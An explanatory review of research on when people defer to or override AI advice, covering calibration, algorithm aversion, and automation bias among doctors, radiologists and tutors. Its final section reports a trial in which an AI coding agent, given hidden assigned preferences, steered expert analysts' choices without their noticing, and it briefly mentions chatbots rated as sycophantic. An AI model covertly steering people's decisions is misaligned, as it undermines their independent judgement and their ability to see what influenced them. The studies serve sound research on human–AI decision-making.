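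The timing of errors may matter as well as their number. For an AI whose accuracy is stable, eight right answers and two wrong ones are the same evidence in any order. But early errors can have a lasting effect on people's beliefs if they make people stop using the AI, because people then stop learning about it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the coloured problems, participants who chose the human in a round never found out whether the AI would have succeeded. Someone who gives up on an AI after two early failures will not see the successes that would have changed her mind. If the same failures had come later, she could have weighed them against a long record.

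Such early errors are common even with a good AI. One that is right 80% of the time will make at least one mistake in its first three answers about half the time. This is a reason to expect early errors to matter more, which fits with earlier research on the importance of first impressions for trust, cited in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). Late errors could matter more if they make a user suspect that an update has made the AI worse.

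### Clues in the AI's answers

Users can't tell from an AI's record which of its next ten answers will be wrong, but the answers may contain clues, such as how certain they sound. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers indicate to some extent when it is likely to be right. Users normally see only the text, which may sound equally confident whether or not the model is likely to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people can mistake polished writing for reliability.

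*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that language models assigned to their answers with the confidence readers inferred from the text. In the experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

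The researchers distinguish two ways readers can be worse than the model's own probabilities at judging whether its answers are right. The "calibration gap" concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy, and the "discrimination gap" concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, a reader who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is well calibrated but cannot tell which answers to override.

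Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high certainty. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. Unlike a general claim about accuracy, wording that varies with the model's confidence can help people choose which answers to doubt. The benefit depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are, so a model that is confidently wrong would still mislead readers.

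The experiments measured how likely people thought the answers were to be right, which is not the same as whether they would override them. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. This probably gave participants more doubtful answers than they would see in ordinary use, and may have made them seem more overconfident.

An AI can also signal doubt by giving no answer. If it advises only when it has good reason to, people should take its advice more seriously. Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment on financial decisions compared an AI that always advised with one that advised selectively. Participants with the selective AI read that it would advise when its input would be beneficial. On the last two decisions, when everyone received advice, self-described experts accepted 53% of the selective AI's recommendations, compared with 38% from the AI that always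 advised. Other participants accepted 68% from the selective AI and 73% from the one that always advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experts don't seem to have thought the selective AI was more competent, because they were not detectably more confident in its recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the 15-percentage-point difference in the experts' acceptance to the lighter burden of weighing up advice, but this accounts for only about 2 of those points.

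People may also judge an adviser by whether they share its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people about their values, then gave them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. For a person who values family, one chatbot recommends family time because being present is how she cares for her children. The second also recommends family time, but because turning down the promotion keeps her free for a bigger offer. The third recommends the promotion because the money will help her care for her children.

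When participants chose a chatbot to ask about a similar dilemma, they picked one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time. They picked one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. This suggests that people may welcome a contrary recommendation from an AI if it appeals to something they care about. However, the preference disappeared when participants chose chatbots for new tasks.

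These results provide little evidence about overrides. The dilemmas had no right answers, and Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person would favour. They also measured which chatbot people wanted to consult, and someone can value an adviser's perspective without following its advice. When there is a right answer, sharing an AI's reasons could even mislead people, because an argument can appeal to a person's values and still be wrong.

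### Judging one's own skill

To decide when to override an AI, people also need to know how good they are at the task themselves. Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 85% of the time will reject advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time, even if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly.

In an experiment with 249 people, He and colleagues looked for this effect and also tested a tutorial on the task. For each of six logic questions, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of the six. Participants then estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers grouped them by whether this estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

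| | Estimate too low | Estimate accurate | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after any disagreement | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answers less often. They also kept fewer of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, whereas stubbornness alone should have led them to keep more. They therefore appear to have been worse at telling good advice from bad, as well as less willing to take advice.

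But the way He and colleagues formed the groups makes this evidence much weaker than it looks. If two people both estimate that they got four questions right, and one got three right and the other five, the first counts as overestimating and the second as underestimating. People who happened to make bad decisions about the advice were more likely to be classed as overestimating, so some of the differences in the table would appear even if self-assessment had no effect on behaviour. The estimates also covered answers given with the AI's help, so someone could overestimate her score because she trusted wrong advice rather than because she overrated her own skill.

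Wolczynski and colleagues avoided these problems by asking people about their financial expertise before the task. With the AI that always advised, self-described experts accepted 38% of its final recommendations, while other people accepted 73%. The difference remained large after adjusting for whether people's first answers were good. People's actual accuracy, used in place of self-rated expertise, did not predict who would respond well to the selective AI, so beliefs about skill seem to have mattered more than skill itself. The results are good evidence that self-described experts override more, but weaker evidence that they override badly, because each decision had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended one to people who had already chosen the other.

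Using an AI can also distort people's view of their own performance. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people did better on a test with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. The AI alone scored higher than the people who used it, who sometimes accepted its wrong answers and overrode its right ones. People who think they are doing well have little reason to reconsider how they use the AI, and without feedback they may never learn that their overrides are lowering their scores.

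## In which kinds of task do people defer most?

Most people have never tested an AI on the question they are asking, so they rely on general ideas about what machines can do. They tend to expect computers to be good with numbers and bad with feelings. These expectations predict fairly well which adviser people say they would choose, but less well how they use the advice they get.

### Facts and feelings

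*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more for tasks they saw as objective (based on measurable facts) than for tasks they saw as subjective (based on opinion or intuition). They thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

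In one experiment, researchers ran four Facebook advertisements offering financial or dating advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, the click rate was 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. There was no real difference for financial advice, at 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm.

People's view of a task is also easy to change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a test of two advertisements for the same algorithmic dating advice. One only mentioned the algorithm. More people clicked on the other, which added that, according to studies, quantifiable data is the best guide to choosing a date.

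People who click to request advice may still ignore it. Another experiment came closer to measuring overrides. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive prices. On the researchers' measure, reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap almost disappeared (0.36 and 0.40) among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

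People relied more on an algorithm's stock forecasts after reading about its skill at composing music, although that skill is poor evidence about the quality of the forecasts. Like a claim about accuracy, the descriptions changed how willing people were to follow the algorithm but didn't help them spot its bad forecasts.

### Pleasure and taste

A similar divide appears when people choose what to buy. In *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations*, Longoni and Cian (2020) report experiments with over 3,000 participants, who generally believed that AI is better than people at judging practical qualities and worse at judging pleasure. In one experiment, described by the University of Virginia's Darden business school, participants chose between a property picked by an estate agent's algorithm and one picked by a human agent. When they thought about practical matters, 60% took the algorithm's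 suggestion, compared with 24% when they thought about how much fun it would be to live there.

Such beliefs can persist even after people try the product. Longoni and Cian gave people identical chocolate cakes and said that either an AI or a human chocolatier had selected the ingredients. People rated the "AI" cake as healthier but less tasty. Sales figures can correct someone's doubts about an algorithm's forecast, but tasting an AI's cake may not correct the expectation that it will be dull, because that expectation may affect how it tastes.

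People who wanted a recommendation that matched their unusual preferences favoured a human over an AI for both practical and pleasurable purchases. But they had little objection to an AI that worked with a person. When an AI narrowed down a range of chocolate bars and a human chocolatier made the final choice, people were as receptive as they were to a human working alone.

None of these choices had a right answer, so the results can show which recommendations people like but not whether they reject bad ones.

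### Medical care

The wish for individual treatment is especially important in medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use care from an AI than comparable care from a human, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about a patient. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

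The finding about other patients suggests that people expected the AI to be less accurate for them than for others, since anyone who simply disliked medical machines should have objected on behalf of others too. They may also have cared less about what happened to strangers. The belief is reasonable for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, but it can't be right for everyone, because the average patient can expect the AI's average accuracy.

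Researchers disagree about how much accuracy people would give up to see a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants preferred a human to an equally accurate AI, but they preferred the AI when it was more accurate. Their average ratings in that case ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI.

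Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence*, reply that when an AI is the more accurate option, people prefer it less strongly than they would an equally accurate human. They say they never claimed that people always refuse an AI. The data support both sides, because people are less willing to choose an AI simply because it is an AI, but a large enough advantage in accuracy outweighs that reluctance.

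In another of the 2019 experiments, people weighed a provider's type (AI or doctor), accuracy and price. Type mattered slightly more than accuracy, and price mattered much less. However, accuracy varied only between 81% and 87%, and it would probably have mattered more if the AI had been right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%.

Most of these participants were choosing who should treat them. That is different from deciding whether to accept a diagnosis an AI has already made, especially for a patient who has no doctor to ask.

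### Moral decisions

People object most clearly to machines when a decision involves life and death. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make various decisions. For life-and-death decisions in a car, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80. Even when the decision to operate saved a child from paralysis, the doctor scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71.

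Participants thought machines could neither fully think nor feel, and in most of the experiments both beliefs statistically explained part of the aversion. Giving a computer an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions didn't significantly increase acceptance.

The computer's success rate affected people's judgements only when they could compare it directly with the doctor's. When participants chose between the two, 7% picked the computer if both succeeded 75% of the time, and 72% picked it if its rate was 95%. In another version, each participant read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then rated either the computer or the doctor. In that version, a 95% success rate made the computer no more acceptable than a 75% rate did. People who use an AI are usually in a similar position to this second group, because they see only one adviser and have no record of their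 own accuracy to compare with it.

These ratings are of machines that make the decision themselves, but people can override an AI only if they have the final say. Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about the operation. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. Many people who don't want a machine to make a moral decision are therefore willing to let it advise the person who does. The studies of medical care and chocolate found much the same, so experiments in which an AI replaces a human probably exaggerate how often people would reject its advice.

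### Harder questions

Deference also varies with task difficulty. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked 1,500 people across three experiments to estimate how many people were in a photograph. Participants could then revise their answer after seeing another estimate, labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, this estimate was always correct.

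In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's. Harder photographs increased the weight of all advice by about 0.15, and the algorithm's by a further 0.04. This extra increase for algorithms appeared in all three experiments. So difficulty mostly makes people defer more to any adviser, with a slightly larger increase for algorithms. In some earlier experiments, difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, and in others it weakened that preference.

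Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find hard. That is compatible with deferring to it more on those problems, because people should compare the AI's chances of being right with their own. Someone might think that an AI is right on 90% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, and that she is right on 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. She would have good reason to follow the AI only on the hard questions.

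It matters more whether people notice bad advice on hard questions. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by about 0.14 when it came from the algorithm, so they were slightly more selective with the algorithm. The gap also changed with difficulty. Bogert and colleagues don't state the direction, but their figures imply that people gave good and bad advice roughly equal weight on the hard photographs. That would make sense, since anyone can see that a group of 10 people isn't 20, but few could say whether a crowd contains 300 or 600. If this reading is right, people defer most on the questions where they are least able to recognise an error.

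### Capability and personal tailoring

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which features of a task matter most. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to find out by combining 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need tailoring to the individual.

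According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each task on both counts. Predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting both meet the two conditions. On average, people preferred AI for such tasks by 0.27 standard deviations and preferred humans for all others by 0.50. This means the average rating of an AI would be at about the 61st percentile of ratings of humans for tasks that meet both conditions, and at about the 31st for the rest.

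The paper's supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, divides the tasks into four groups. These figures leave out eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI, and the last column shows the range in which the results of about 80% of similar studies should fall.

| AI seems more capable than humans? | Tailoring seems necessary? | Average preference | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
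| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Most of these ranges include zero, so knowing a task's group is not enough to predict a particular study's result. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that the two factors explain a little over a third of the real variation between results. The share is about a quarter when the analysis keeps the extreme results and divides the tasks at the median ratings.

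People prefer AI for tasks at which it seems better than humans. The researchers also had 13 people rate how emotional each task was, and this made little difference by itself. Where AI seemed more capable, the average preference for AI was slightly positive for both unemotional tasks (0.07) and emotional ones (0.18). Where it seemed less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. People may avoid algorithms for dating mainly because they think algorithms are bad at it, as Castelo and colleagues also argue.

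The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about overrides than its size suggests, because it combines attitudes with behaviour and the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes. In the studies where people favoured AI, their stated attitudes therefore tended to overstate how much they would use it. A separate meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often a product of how researchers study it.

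### Advice from chatbots

The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' collection date from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot that could discuss a moral dilemma or a pension. Later work suggests that people's attitudes to AI still vary by field, but that these attitudes poorly predict whether people follow its advice.

Moral advice is the clearest case of a task where people are reluctant to defer to AI. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with 2,604 participants. People trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. They especially distrusted advisers who would harm a few people for the greater good, and they expected AI to favour such decisions. Even when participants agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than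 with a human.

Yet *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people's moral judgements follow the chatbot's advice even when it gives no reasons. If so, people can be influenced by an adviser they say they distrust, and good arguments can't fully explain its influence.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a decision about donating after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots had offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. But donation decisions did not differ across the three groups. Participants may have listened politely and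 then done what they already intended to do. Or some advisers may have encouraged donations while others discouraged them, and the effects cancelled out.

In finance, people start with no strong preference between an algorithm and a human expert. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 people in Britain to imagine investing part of their income and to choose between the two. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint. Expected profits mattered far more than who made the decision. When the expected return was 21% with the algorithm and 3% with the expert, the average was 6.20, and when the returns were reversed it was 1.78. Participants also preferred an adviser who left them the final say, but the effect was small.

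How advice is written may matter more than its source. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment on eight financial decisions that varied the style of the advice and its label independently while keeping the recommendation the same. People intended to rely more on advice written in the style of an expert than on advice in the style of an AI or an online community, even when it had no label.

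In the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes and by Greubel and colleagues, which measured behaviour, people followed AI advice at least as readily as human advice.

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports that human advice influenced people more than AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable, but not when their accuracy varied. People may therefore favor human advice less when they have explicit information about each adviser's accuracy.

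None of these chatbot experiments tested medical, legal or emotional advice. The results from finance are a poor guide to those fields, because people already had little objection to AI in finance. Moral advice is a closer parallel, but the evidence is mixed.

| Task | Stated preference | Observed deference | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates and forecasts | Often AI, if people haven't seen it err | More weight on advice labelled as an algorithm's | Good, from several experiments on behaviour |
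| Harder estimates | Little evidence | More weight on all advice, and slightly more again on an algorithm's | Good for counting people in photographs, conflicting elsewhere |
| Investments | None, or slightly human | Similar weight on human and AI advice | Moderate |
| Dating | Human | Fewer clicks on an algorithm's advertisement | Weak, because clicks don't show whether people follow advice |
| Taste and pleasure | Human | More people choose a human's recommendation | Moderate, but from before modern chatbots |
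| Medical care for oneself | Human if equally accurate, AI if clearly better | Little evidence on whether patients follow AI advice | Good for preferences, weak for behaviour |
| Moral questions | Usually human | ChatGPT influenced judgements, but chatbots didn't change donations | Good for preferences, mixed for behaviour |

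## Do professionals override AI more accurately than lay people?

If people defer most on questions where they can't recognise errors, professionals should override AI more accurately, because they can answer more of the questions in their field without help. But they may also override an AI simply because they are sure of themselves, as the self-described finance experts in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment seemed to be. Experiments have found both patterns. Experienced doctors correct more wrong advice than other doctors without rejecting more right advice, though they still accept many errors. Trained tutors overrode an AI more often than lay people did, but no more accurately.

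### Specialists and other doctors

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients and received a suggested diagnosis for each, of which six were right and two were wrong. Human experts had produced all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

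Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, while the other doctors' ratings did not clearly differ. But the label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses. As in Musso and Kappes's investment games, people's opinion of an adviser poorly predicted whether they followed its advice.

Of the radiologists, 28% diagnosed correctly both times they received wrong advice, and 28% diagnosed incorrectly both times. Of the other doctors, 17% were correct both times and 42% were incorrect both times. These shares, combined with the differences in accuracy between right and wrong advice that Gaube and colleagues report, imply roughly the following rates.

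| | Wrong diagnosis despite right advice | Right diagnosis despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 10% | 50% |
| Internal and emergency doctors | 25% | 38% |

The radiologists did better in both columns, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong and not just more willing to override. When the advice was wrong, they still misdiagnosed about half the time. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and nobody diagnosed them without advice.

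Doctors often followed wrong advice while feeling less confident about it, which suggests they had some suspicion but not enough to act on. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors within each group would be misled.

### Three levels of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) shows the effect of experience within one specialty. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the share of mammograms that radiologists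 at each experience level rated correctly.

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups rejected correct suggestions about equally often, but the very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. This again suggests that expertise improves override accuracy, though the groups were small. The rating scale also has several categories, so someone who noticed an error could still choose another wrong rating. Part of the experts' advantage may therefore come from finding the right rating after rejecting the wrong one.

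As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists did not also read mammograms without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes the AI's suggestions caused. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) suggests that wrong advice does cause mistakes. In the simulation it describes, 223 healthcare professionals were much less accurate than usual when an AI gave them wrong output.

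Wrong advice may mislead experts by changing where they look. A later mammography study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the median radiologist found fell from 71% to 39%, and radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

A flawed aid can even reduce skilled professionals' accuracy more than that of less skilled ones. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an older kind of computer aid. With the aid, the six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers. Less skilled readers would have missed many of these cancers anyway, so an aid that missed them could do less harm.

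### When experts reject good advice

Experts can also lose accuracy by overriding too much. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with access therefore gained little from a model that scored much higher on its own. The scores don't show why, but some doctors may have rejected its good answers, while others may never have asked it the right question.

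*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) recorded what doctors did when they disagreed with an AI. Ear specialists and doctors in training made 1,300 diagnoses from images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 cases.

| | Disagreements with the AI | Switched to the AI's diagnosis | Right final diagnoses among those who did not switch |
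|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior trainees | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior trainees | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's recommendation more often than either group of trainees. Their rejections were right much more often than the junior trainees' but no more often than the senior trainees', and more than half still ended in a wrong diagnosis. Across all three groups, when doctors accepted a recommendation that contradicted their own diagnosis, the final diagnosis was right 96% of the time.

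Some mistakes that look like bad overrides may have little to do with the AI. In the same study, doctors changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of these cases the AI's answer had matched their first one. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern among doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that damages the lining of the gullet. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right answer that the AI's suggestion supported. The researchers treat this as algorithm aversion, but doctors may also change their minds about a difficult image because they look at it twice.

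*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a broader review of medical studies, finds no consistent pattern. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found it helped non-experts more, and two found it helped experts more. Four of five studies of attitudes found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful, but findings on behaviour were more mixed. In an earlier version of the review, four studies found that experts agreed with AI less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship. These counts don't distinguish between correct and incorrect AI advice.

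### Tutors who override more

The clearest comparison between professionals and lay people comes from education. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website for online studies. Everyone first learned what makes praise effective, such as crediting a student's effort instead of her talent. They then judged whether tutors' responses to a student met this standard. GPT-4 advised them, and the researchers selected the questions so that its advice was right on 80% of them.

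Participants answered 20 questions without the AI and 20 with its verdict on the screen from the start. In other rounds, the verdict came with an explanation from the AI.

| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Right verdicts overridden | 20.6% | 13.4% |
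| d′ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The tutors and the online participants were equally poor at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with the same d′, but the tutors were more willing to disagree with the AI. They followed fewer wrong verdicts, which makes them look more discerning if only over-reliance is measured, but they also overrode more right ones. Since most of the verdicts were right, this made their final answers less accurate. Both groups would have scored 80% by following the AI every time.

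The tutors were also no better than the online participants at judging praise without the AI, so their training may not have made them experts at this task. They were young (22 on average), and the short lesson at the start may have taught the online participants much of what the tutors already knew. The right answers were also partly a matter of opinion. Two senior tutors labelled the responses and a learning scientist settled their disagreements, so some of the tutors' "mistakes" may reflect reasonable differences in judgement.

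Most of what the study counts as over-reliance would have happened without any AI advice. In the round without AI, tutors were wrong on 51.6% of the questions where the AI would have been wrong, and online participants on 53.6%. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised these error rates by 14 and 22 percentage points.

Written explanations from the AI didn't make either group more selective about when to override it. When the AI gave its reasons, people followed more of its wrong verdicts and overrode fewer of its right ones, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They also spent longer on each question.

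### Doctors trained to use AI

The tutors knew about teaching, but the study did not test what they knew about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

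The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers offered half of the doctors its unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong ones. After statistical adjustments, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. Three physicians also graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received some wrong recommendations scored 14 points lower after adjustment.

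These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong recommendations reduced accuracy on the other three from about 90% to between 54% and 62%. The doctors therefore seem to have reached the right diagnosis more than half the time despite wrong recommendations, but they also missed many diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

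The trial is good evidence that AI errors can still mislead doctors who have taken a course on AI. It can't show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. It also can't show whether the doctors would have done better without the AI, since both groups could use it.

### Decisions with no right answer

Professionals also make many decisions that have no clearly right answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied such decisions in a randomised trial published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another, analysed data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

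Participants advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of roughly 3–4%, but had not defined productivity. To estimate the gain, participants had to make four choices.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
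| Method | Compare how farms changed after some of them joined | Compare the farms' levels of productivity, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Those that had joined | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count more |

Both options were defensible in each case. According to the Chinese technology site 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

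For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Nobody suspected that its preferences had been assigned.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Unless some people deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin flip that decided which option it favoured determined about 72% of the choices, and the other 28% would have been the same either way.

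The trial measures how much the agent influenced people. Because both options were defensible, no override was corrective or harmful, and d′ can't be calculated. The 86% figure therefore doesn't mean that participants were wrong 86% of the time, or at all. An analyst with no preference between two reasonable methods loses nothing by accepting a suggestion.

Many participants probably had no preference. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

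But the agent also changed the minds of people who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them, about 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Berger and colleagues found a much lower rate, 34%, when an AI rightly contradicted people. One likely reason is that the agent could argue its case in conversation and only had to show that its option was reasonable. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

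An agent that settles each choice can still determine the conclusion. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent was also assigned a preference about the recommendation itself. People were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the option it favored, but that difference could be due to chance. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier technical choices.

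When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. People asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it, so not mentioning the agent isn't necessarily a sign of self-deception. Still, a manager who read these explanations could easily mistake them for independent judgements.

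Professional experience may make people's accounts of what influenced them less reliable. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses. Estate agents' valuations followed these prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

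### Did experience protect the analysts?

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The participants were also fairly similar, since all had passed a test of causal inference and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. The trial included no lay people for comparison.

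The trial's participants were also experts in statistical methods who knew little about farming. Whether a cooperative should care more about yield per hectare or yield relative to costs depends on its members' needs, and an agricultural economist might have had firmer views. The trial therefore shows that statistical expertise alone offered little protection when choices also depended on knowledge of another field.

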